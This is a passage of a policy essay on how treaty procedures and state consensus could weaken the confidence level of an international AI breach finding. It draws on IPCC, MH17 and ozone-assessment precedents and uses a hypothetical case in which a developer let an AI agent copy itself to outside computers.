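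Ho and colleagues compare their governance organisation to bodies including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The IAEA's inspectors report possible violations of nuclear safeguards, but its 35-state Board of Governors decides whether a country has failed to comply. In September 2005, the board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. The Financial Action Task Force decides by consensus. An AI body modelled on the IAEA could therefore find against a country even if several others objected, while one modelled on the task force would have to overcome those objections first.

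A treaty could also leave the finding to experts and let states vote only on the penalty, as the OPCW did over Syria. It would still need to set a standard of proof, because the same incident could count as a breach under "reasonable grounds to believe" but not under "beyond reasonable doubt".

Ho and colleagues doubted that states could agree on much of this soon. They expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult", although they thought rival powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

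## Would states bargain over the confidence level of an AI breach finding?

States would probably bargain over the confidence level if the accused could block the text. No international body has yet issued an AI breach finding, so this is an inference from how governments have treated climate summaries and investigations of other states. How far bargaining could change the finding would depend on the likelihood scale and on who could object.

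### A finding at 93%

Suppose twenty states sign a treaty that bars AI developers from letting an agent copy itself onto computers the developers don't control. Investigators later report a 93% probability that a developer in one of those states, Arvenia, broke this rule. The treaty allows penalties only if a breach is at least "very likely", meaning 90% or more. All twenty states, including Arvenia, must approve the wording of the finding before publication.

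Arvenia will accept "likely" at most, because a stronger finding would expose it to penalties. Belmar, a rival, leads the states that want "very likely". The investigators refuse to sign a false statement, but they would rather publish a weak but true one than nothing.

If the talks fail, there is no finding and no penalty. That suits Arvenia, so it can wait. Belmar gains nothing from failure, except perhaps the chance to blame Arvenia for it. If Belmar insists on "very likely" to the end, there will be no finding. If it prefers a public "likely" to no finding, it will eventually give way, as long as the investigators can accept the word.

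On the IPCC's nested scale, they can, because "likely" is still true at 93%. Arvenia escapes the penalty and nobody has signed anything false.

Now suppose the treaty uses a disjoint scale, on which the ranges do not overlap and "likely" stops at 90%. The investigators refuse "likely" because it is false at 93%, and Arvenia blocks "very likely" even though it is true.

| Wording | True on the nested scale? | True on the disjoint scale? | Allows a penalty? | Acceptable to Arvenia? |
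| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Extremely likely" (95% or more) | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Very likely" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Likely" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "May have crossed" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No sentence | – | – | No | Yes |

In Brussels, delegates ended a similar deadlock by deleting the confidence level and keeping the rest of the sentence. That would not work here, because it would leave "the developer crossed the red line", which presents a 93% probability as a fact. The states would have to drop the whole sentence or use a word with no probability range, such as "may". A scale whose ranges don't overlap therefore prevents the downgrade to "likely", but if the states must reach consensus, the result could be even less informative.

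Belmar cannot get a matching concession. If it requests "extremely likely", the investigators must refuse, because 93% is below 95%. Equal pressure from both sides would therefore still tend to weaken the finding. Weaker wording would hurt the accused if the evidence were in its favour. If the probability of a breach were only 7%, the investigators could truthfully replace "very unlikely" with "unlikely", which would leave Arvenia under more suspicion than the evidence justified.

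Budescu (2016) urged the IPCC to replace its overlapping categories with mutually exclusive ones and to match them to how the public understands the words. He wanted to improve communication, but the effect on bargaining is another reason to make the change.

### An argument about the number

On a disjoint scale, Arvenia could still get "likely" by persuading the investigators that the probability was below 90%. Their estimate of 93% is odds of about 13.3 to 1, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1, so an argument that cut the odds by a third would be enough. Arvenia might show, for example, that some of the network logs could have come from an authorised test. If the investigators had started at 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, Arvenia would have to cut the odds by a factor of eleven.

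That is a better argument to have, because Arvenia has to address the evidence. If its point about the logs is sound, "likely" is the right word and the penalty should lapse.

But an estimate so close to the threshold will often be open to honest dispute. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that small changes in assumptions can greatly change an estimate when data are scarce. The paper covers models of future harm, but an investigator judging incomplete logs would face the same problem. A treaty that permits penalties at 90% and forbids them at 89% can't allow for this uncertainty as the IPCC scale does, because the boundaries between the scale's categories are "fuzzy" (Canada in Changing Climate, *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*).

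### How many states can object?

Other states might object too, perhaps because they dislike the precedent. Suppose that each state has a 2% chance of objecting to a given sentence, whatever the others do. The chance that none of *n* states objects is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one objection is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

| States that can object | Chance of at least one objection |
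| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 40 | 55% |
| 111 (average attendance when the IPCC approves a Synthesis Report summary) | 89% |
| 195 (all IPCC members) | 98% |

So even if every state is very easy to satisfy, a large consensus body should expect someone to object to almost every sentence. The table shows how often a dispute would begin. Fewer sentences may change, since IPCC delegations often drop their objections.

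In practice, though, states do not object independently. Hughes reports in *The Politics of Approval* that delegations coordinate to some extent through the blocs they form in climate negotiations. If 195 states belonged to ten blocs, and each bloc decided as one and had a 2% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would fall from 98% to about 18%. A badly drafted sentence could instead give many states a reason to object at once.

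States can also let another state object for them. Hughes notes that other countries with deep interests in fossil fuels can leave objections to Saudi Arabia, which then bears the diplomatic consequences. More states may therefore want a change than speak up for one, and another state might take over if the usual objector stayed away.

The accused state affects the chance of an objection to a breach finding far more than the average state does. If the accused, Arvenia, is 95% likely to object, the chance of at least one objection is at least 95% whether the treaty has 20 members or 195. Removing Arvenia's veto would lower that chance more than shrinking the membership would, but its allies would still have vetoes. With five allies, each 50% likely to object, the chance of at least one objection would be 97% if they decided separately and 50% if they all followed the same leader.

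The calculation also assumes that one objection can delay the text. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a different rule before governments created the panel. A council of 40 states would review the experts' annual report, and any state could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 states. Under that rule, Arvenia could not get "likely" by itself. But the report as a whole would also need two-thirds approval, so a group of 14 states could bargain over the wording by threatening to withhold approval.

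### Why it could be worse than in the IPCC

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe saw the appeal of an AI body modelled on the IPCC, but thought that consensus had made the IPCC vulnerable to governments that wanted conservative estimates of risk. They expected similar pressure over AI, because frontier developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. Ho and colleagues wrote that an international commission on AI would benefit from, and might require, a "clear buffer" between its experts and policymakers.

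Jackson and colleagues also note that IPCC reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of model projections. This is weak evidence of government pressure because scientists have other reasons to be cautious, although Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) counted exposure to politically motivated debates among the causes of that caution. The investigators in Arvenia's case might likewise write "likely" in their first draft to avoid a fight.

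Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, called the line-by-line approval of summaries the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem". They also asked the UN's AI panel to use calibrated confidence language. Such language would make the panel's reports clearer, but if governments ever gained the right to approve them, delegations would have more reason to fight over a stated confidence level than over a vague word like "may".

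A breach finding would probably attract more pressure than a climate finding. A sentence about global warming affects many countries a little, whereas the sentence about Arvenia's developer would harm mainly Arvenia. Its government would therefore have more reason to keep objecting after other governments had tired.

The threshold for penalties would add to this. Readers of a climate report can treat 89% and 91% as nearly the same, but under the treaty, penalties would be possible at 91% and not at 89%. If the penalties would cost Arvenia $10 billion, it could offer Belmar large concessions on trade or security in return for one weaker word.

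Much of the evidence would also be secret. Companies would want to protect their code, and investigators might not want to publish a dangerous technique. Participants in the workshop favoured sharing general insights widely while keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. This is sensible for security, but delegates outside those bodies could not judge whether 93% was right. Arvenia could also cite trade secrets to withhold a record that would hurt its case.

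IPCC authors can reject a change that conflicts with the chapters and the published research behind them, which Hughes calls an "anchor". Writing in 2023, Ho and colleagues noted that one recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers, whereas they found relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI. There is more now, but general AI papers would not show what happened on one developer's servers. The investigators would have to use their own file as the anchor, and Arvenia could attack it as the work of a few people.

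Few states would be able to check that file. Even with published climate science, 6 of the 19 developing countries and economies in transition that answered an IPCC survey had not carried out a government review of any report from two assessment cycles. Hughes thinks the true share was probably higher. The states with the most expertise in advanced AI would probably include the accused or its main rivals. The others might have to decide whom to trust, and could follow their allies.

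### What could restrain the bargaining

Good technical records would help most with objections about the evidence. Suppose the investigators find a tamper-resistant server log that would be ten times more probable if the developer had crossed the line than if it had not. The odds of a breach would rise from 13.3 to 1 to about 133 to 1, a probability of just over 99%. Arvenia would then need an argument that cut those odds almost fifteenfold to bring the probability below 90%. The log would make it more embarrassing to downgrade the finding to "likely", but the downgraded finding would still be true because the scale is nested.

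A narrow question would also help limit bargaining. "Did this agent copy itself to an outside server in March?" leaves less room for argument than "Did the developer lose control of its AI?" With a narrow question, delegates would have fewer other passages to trade. IPCC summaries contain many, and the 2022 summary on limiting climate change grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval.

A state that can't win an argument about confidence may try to change the claim instead. Hughes found that Saudi Arabia often questioned certainty terms in 2007, but in the 2022 session it intervened at least seven times to add the word "unabated" to passages on cutting emissions. Arvenia might likewise accept "very likely" if the sentence said that the agent had copied itself "without authorisation by senior management", and then argue that the treaty did not cover such cases. The treaty would have to define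 the breach precisely enough to rule this out.

Rival states would resist a downgrade, as fourteen countries did in Paris in 2007. Belmar might have its own intelligence on the incident and could use it to expose a bad argument. But under consensus, Belmar can block "likely" but can't impose "very likely". It may not want the stronger wording anyway if it expects investigators to examine one of its own developers next. Two rivals with large AI industries could quietly agree to weak wording because it suits them both.

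Hughes writes that delegations also have to use delaying tactics sparingly, because lasting bad feeling can make them less effective later. Saudi Arabia's long-serving chief delegate became notorious for obstruction, and leaked US diplomatic cables suggested that some in his own government thought he had misjudged the mood of the climate talks. The Saudi team later got new leaders, which Hughes interprets as an attempt to regain influence.

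Public scrutiny would probably restrain Arvenia's allies more than Arvenia, because they have less to gain from a weaker term and might not want to be seen defending a breach. Arvenia's reputation will suffer if the finding stands, so it may have little more to lose by objecting. This restraint would disappear if the states settled the wording in a closed contact group.

### The case for letting states bargain

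The best argument for bargaining is that a finding everyone has approved can do more than a stronger one the accused rejects. De Pryck writes that approval gives governments a sense of ownership of the summaries, and Geden (2025) notes that governments do not usually question the summaries in UN climate talks. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, cites research that credits approved summaries with a "perceived binding force", and stresses the scientists' power to veto changes. If Arvenia signed a finding that said "likely", it would struggle to claim the next day that the investigators had made everything up.

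Arvenia may also be right. If the investigators' estimates are accurate, 7 of every 100 developers they accuse with 93% confidence will be innocent. The accused knows its own systems best and may spot a mistake that nobody else could, just as India helped to find the error about the Himalayan glaciers.

States might not join a treaty if they had no say in findings against them. Jackson and colleagues report a likely trade-off, in which broad participation adds legitimacy but makes agreement harder and invites strategic pressure, while a small specialist body may struggle to win trust or get access to information.

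These are good reasons to let Arvenia see the draft, challenge the evidence and publish a reply, but weaker reasons to let it block the text. An innocent state and a guilty one would both object to "very likely", so the objection is almost no evidence of who is right. The investigators can learn from Arvenia's explanation of the logs whether or not Arvenia has a veto.

The authors' veto also protects the finding less well than Bommasani's account suggests, because on a nested scale it would not stop the downgrade to "likely". Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that a focus on consensus can lead the IPCC to play down extreme possibilities, and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

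Ownership is also worth less here. A climate summary contains many findings, so a government that weakens one still endorses the rest. Arvenia would be endorsing a single sentence, and only after removing the word that allowed a penalty. It could later cite the unanimous "likely" as proof that the case had fallen short, much as China cited the joint WHO report.

The argument about participation is harder to answer. A treaty that the main AI powers refuse to join might be worse than one with negotiable findings, and nobody knows which terms they would accept. But the joint study in Wuhan suggests that letting a state help draft the findings does not guarantee access to its data. States that want room for compromise could also bargain over the penalty, which is a political decision, instead of the 93% figure.

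## Which procedures keep the confidence level tied to the evidence?

In the treaty example, Arvenia could weaken "very likely" to "likely" because the finding needed its consent. One remedy is to let the experts set the confidence level and have governments negotiate only the rest of the sentence.

### Experts fix the grade

The IPCC came close to this at Interlaken in 2023, when its chair reminded delegates that authors decide on qualifiers, though that is a custom rather than a written rule.

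A firm rule would protect the grade, but states could still change the claim it applies to. Suppose Arvenia persuades the other states to add "without authorisation by senior management" to the 93% finding. If the investigators think there is an 80% chance that managers had not authorised the copying, the longer claim has a probability of 74% (0.93 × 0.8). The investigators would then have to grade it "likely", and Arvenia would escape the penalty even though no state had changed the grade directly.

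The investigators would therefore also need to lock the central claim, or publish their grade for the original claim beside the new one. Governments would still control structure, emphasis and explanation, where many of their comments are useful.

### Experts issue the finding

Under a more complete separation, experts alone determine the whole finding, and governments decide only what to do about it. The scientific assessments for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, have long worked this way.

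The assessment appears every four years. For the 2026 edition, the authors sent two drafts to outside reviewers and then met in Geneva from 20 to 24 July to settle the Executive Summary. According to the timeline from NOAA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the summary goes to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in September and the full report by the end of December. The timeline lists no approval by governments. The Geneva session is called a "Panel Review Meeting" in the timeline and the "Final Author Meeting" in NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

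Governments are still involved in the ozone assessment. WMO and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) produce it with NOAA, NASA and the European Commission, and two of the four co-chairs work for the US agencies. But those two take part as scientists, and no delegation can block a sentence. The co-chairs take important new issues to the treaty's members, according to WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting*, and the members decide how to respond.

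The reports have been influential without line-by-line approval. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes them as direct scientific input to a treaty that every country eventually signed. Governments have strengthened that treaty several times, including in 2016, when they agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. It is hard to say how much the assessments contributed, but governments evidently don't need to negotiate every sentence of a report before acting on it.

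However, a breach finding accuses someone, whereas an ozone assessment mainly describes the atmosphere. The investigations in Syria are a closer precedent, because experts named the culprit and states voted only on the penalty. But the pressure then shifted to the investigators' mandate, budget, credibility and access to evidence.

Ho and colleagues listed both the IPCC and UNEP's Scientific Assessment Panel as models for an international commission on AI. These bodies give governments very different powers over the text, so anyone proposing "an IPCC for AI" needs to specify whether governments would approve the text.

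### The accused state replies in print

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, air accident investigators must hear interested governments but don't need their consent. The investigating state must send its draft final report to the other states involved, including those where the aircraft was registered, designed and built. If comments arrive within 60 days, the investigators must either amend the draft to include the substance of the comments or, if the commenting state wishes, append them to the report, according to the rule as quoted in training slides from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation.

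The Dutch Safety Board used this procedure after a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The Board was investigating the cause, not who was to blame, but Russia had an obvious interest in the result. The Board's *Appendix V Consultation Part A* prints the disputed passages from the draft, each state's proposed changes and arguments, and the Board's replies.

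One of Russia's requests was close to a downgrade. The draft said that investigators had considered other scenarios and "excluded" them, and Russia wanted it to say that other scenarios could have caused the break-up. The Board refused, saying it was "correct to state that the other scenarios are all excluded". Russia had argued that an air-to-air missile remained possible. The Board answered that no known air-to-air missile contained the bow-tie-shaped fragments found in the wreckage, and that a simulated 40 kg warhead, typical of such missiles, could not reproduce the damage.

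Some of Russia's other comments improved the report:

- Russia complained that the draft assumed from the start that a Buk, a ground-launched missile system, was responsible. The Board rearranged the text to introduce the Buk only when it presented evidence for it.
- Russia asked for more detail on the fragments. The Board partly agreed and added information about the four that had kept a distinctive shape.
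- Almaz-Antey, the Buk's Russian manufacturer, supplied new data on the warhead, which the investigators used in their simulations.

The Board did not accept a test that Almaz-Antey had run without telling the other states, because those states had no chance to validate it. It also turned down Ukraine's request that the report call the groups controlling the crash area "illegal armed groups", saying that it tried to use politically neutral terms.

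Russia may have won one concession on wording. According to RFE/RL's *How Dutch Investigators Rebuffed Russia's Alternative MH17 Theories*, an earlier draft apparently listed Russian armed forces among the participants in the conflict. Russia objected that it was not a party, and the final report left them out. The Board may have been responding to pressure or again trying to stay neutral. Because it published the exchange, readers can at least see what Russia asked for.

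Printing the comments did not persuade Russia to accept the report. A Russian aviation official called the number of inconsistencies "off the charts" and said Russia would investigate for itself, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Media Officials Continue Assault on Dutch MH17 Report*. The procedure also did not produce the missing raw radar data. Russia had kept a video of its radar screen but not the data, and insisted that this met international rules. The Board disagreed, and ICAO supported the Board.

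### When investigators don't print the reply

The Annex 13 procedure failed after the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. Ethiopia investigated, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) commented on the draft because the aircraft was American. The NTSB thought the investigators had paid too little attention to human factors, including how the crew responded to the emergency. It found the revised draft inadequate too and sent longer comments.

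Ethiopia's final report neither incorporated those comments nor appended them. According to the NTSB (2022), it only linked to an outdated version. The NTSB then took the unusual step of publishing the comments itself. It also found that the report had changed significantly since the last draft it had seen, and it published further comments in January 2023.

Both countries had an interest in the answer. The Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing, a US company, and more attention to the crew could have shifted some of the blame to Ethiopia's national airline. But AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) described harsh criticism of the Ethiopian report from French investigators too. France is home to much of Airbus, Boeing's main rival, so loyalty to Boeing is unlikely to explain their criticism.

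An AI treaty could avoid this problem by having someone other than the investigators publish the replies. It could also give the accused state a final chance to comment if the finding changes after the first round. Both steps would take time, and some replies might contain trade secrets or details of a dangerous technique, so someone would have to decide what to redact.

### Publishing the draft and naming dissenters

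The Dutch appendix also made changes visible. Governments could do something similar in the IPCC by publishing the authors' last draft alongside the approved summary. If they had done so in 2007, readers of the Brussels summary would have seen that the header on natural systems had lost its "very high confidence". De Pryck mentions a more modest proposal to give more prominence to the chapters and Technical Summaries, which governments are less likely to have toned down.

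A published draft doesn't show why a confidence grade changed. A reader might assume that a government forced the authors to weaken a sentence when it had caught an error, as India did with the Himalayan glaciers. Each change therefore needs a short reason and the name of whoever requested it. Authors who know the draft will be published could also soften it in advance.

If the draft comes out before the talks, governments may be embarrassed to compromise in public. Publishing it afterwards lets them negotiate more freely, but they still know that readers can compare it with the approved text.

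Named dissents have worked reasonably well in US intelligence estimates, but governments in the IPCC rarely use them. A treaty could require objecting states to be named, so that no government could block a sentence anonymously.

Naming individual experts is riskier, because an investigator from the accused state might face punishment at home for supporting the finding. The report could instead state that five of seven investigators considered a breach "very likely" and two considered it "likely", and give both groups' reasons. Readers would still have to avoid treating the split as a vote.

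### Taking away the veto

The MH17 case later produced a formal breach finding. In March 2022, Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before ICAO's 36-state Council. Russia suspended its participation in 2024, according to Gwara Media's *Russia was found responsible for downing Malaysia Airlines MH17 flight in 2014* (2025), but the case continued. On 12 May 2025, the Council voted that Russia had breached its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The UK Government's *MH17* (2025) described the vote as "a clear majority".

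Under the Chicago Convention, a Council member can't vote on a dispute it is a party to. This rule would have stopped Russia from voting in its own defence, but Russia had already lost its seat in 2022. If decisions had required consensus, a single Russian ally on the Council could have blocked this one.

The procedure took more than three years from the complaint to the vote. It was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between states. ICAO announced the result before the Council had issued its reasons, so readers initially could not tell how the Council had weighed the evidence. Because governments voted on the finding itself, a state could in principle vote with its allies whatever the evidence showed.

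Requiring a large majority can protect an accused state from its rivals, but it also gives that state's allies more power. Suppose Arvenia is accused and has no vote, and a decision needs two-thirds of the other 19 states, or 13 votes. If the states have to approve the investigators' finding, seven of Arvenia's allies can block it and bargain for "likely". If the states have to vote to change the finding, those seven are six votes short of weakening it. Whether the requirement protects the investigators' wording therefore depends on whether that wording stands when a vote fails.

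Thirteen hostile states could still strengthen the finding without good evidence. To prevent this, the treaty could require the investigators' consent for any change, or let states vote only on the penalty.

### Numbers instead of words

If the investigators publish 93%, nobody can replace it with 75% without openly changing their estimate. But they have to give the number itself or a narrow range such as 90–95%, because "more than 66%", like the word "likely", is also compatible with 93%.

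Numbers also help readers interpret probability terms. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) asked people in 24 countries what probabilities IPCC sentences conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the sentence gave the numerical range beside the word, their answers moved closer to the official meanings and they distinguished the terms better. Without the numbers, readers may notice little difference between "very likely" and "likely", so a downgrade from one to the other would attract less attention.

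*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 888,000 tournament forecasts of political events became less accurate when rounded to broad categories like those used by intelligence agencies. The extra detail therefore contained real information, which is evidence against a version of the common objection that a figure like 93% suggests more precision than the evidence allows. However, forecasters in such tournaments can learn from their results, while investigators of AI breaches would have few past cases to learn from and might never find out whether they were right.

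Replacing words with numbers doesn't remove the incentive to bargain. If penalties started at 90%, Arvenia would press for 89% instead of for "likely". The investigators would still need to state their confidence in the estimate, because an estimate of 93% could rest on complete server logs or on one witness.

### What government approval adds

Any rule that takes control of the wording away from governments defeats part of the purpose of approval. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN summit in 2009 that all the world's governments had approved its latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". Campaign groups have also used the summaries as evidence in court, as De Pryck notes, and their case may be stronger if they can show that the government being sued approved the text.

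An AI treaty could benefit in the same way, because a court in Arvenia might take an approved finding more seriously than one its government had always rejected.

But approval binds governments less than Pachauri suggested. In October 2018, the United States allowed approval of the summary on 1.5°C of warming but stated for the record that it did not endorse all the findings. At the UN climate conference that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed "welcoming" the report because they were concerned that others could use it to call for more stringent action.

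The US statement did not identify any finding as wrong, and the dispute in December was about how the conference should respond to the report. Approval may therefore have discouraged direct attacks on the science, but it did not stop governments from resisting the report's use. A state facing a penalty would care most about that use. Arvenia could allow a finding to be approved and announce the same day that it did not endorse it.

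Requiring governments to approve a summary can also leave them without one. UNEP's *Global Environment Outlook*, a report published roughly every five years, has come with a summary negotiated line by line since 1997. In late October 2025, governments met for five days but failed to approve the summary of the seventh edition. UNEP said this had never happened before, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

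Robert Watson, a co-chair of the report, told the BBC that the United States skipped the meeting in Nairobi, then joined by teleconference "at the very end" to say it could not agree with most of the report. He said its objections covered climate change, biodiversity, fossil fuels, plastics and subsidies. This is his account as quoted in *EXPOSED*, an article by the campaign group Power Shift Africa. The article's title accuses the United States of hijacking the report, but the article also mentions US allies, so the United States may not have been alone.

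UNEP still launched the full report of about 1,240 pages on 9 December, with an Executive Summary that governments had not negotiated (SDG Knowledge Hub). UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, called the failure "regrettable" but said the report's integrity was not in question. Governments then couldn't agree on how to reflect the report in their decisions at that month's UN Environment Assembly (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). An approved summary might have made that easier, but the same disagreements could have caused both failures.

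The scientists did not have to weaken their findings to get them published. If the investigators in the treaty example could likewise publish after a fixed deadline, Arvenia could withhold its approval but could not suppress the 93% figure. The treaty would also have to allow penalties without an approved finding, or Arvenia would still have a good reason to block approval.

### Comparing the options

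A treaty could combine several of these procedures. Letting experts issue the finding works particularly well with printing the accused state's reply, because the accused can then correct errors but not veto the result. None of these procedures forces a state to hand over its records, so all of them would need separate rules on access to evidence.

| Option | Pressure it removes | Pressure it leaves |
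| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts fix the grade, governments edit the rest | Bargaining over the confidence or likelihood term | Changes to the claim, caution by authors before the talks |
| Experts issue the finding, governments decide the response | Bargaining over any of the wording | Appointments, budget, mandate and attacks on credibility |
| The last draft is published | Hidden downgrades during approval | Open downgrades, softening before the draft |
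| Dissents are printed with names | The need to settle on one weak grade, anonymous objections | Retaliation against dissenters, readers who count votes |
| The accused state's comments are appended | The claim that nobody heard its side | Public rejection, investigators who ignore or omit comments |
| The accused has no vote | Its own veto | Its allies' votes |
| A large majority is needed to change the finding | Blocking by one state or a small group | Large alliances that want a weaker or stronger finding |
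| Numbers replace words | Quiet use of a weaker word that is still true | Arguments over the number, especially near a threshold |
| Experts publish if governments fail to agree | Suppression of the finding by delay | Refusal to endorse it or act on it |
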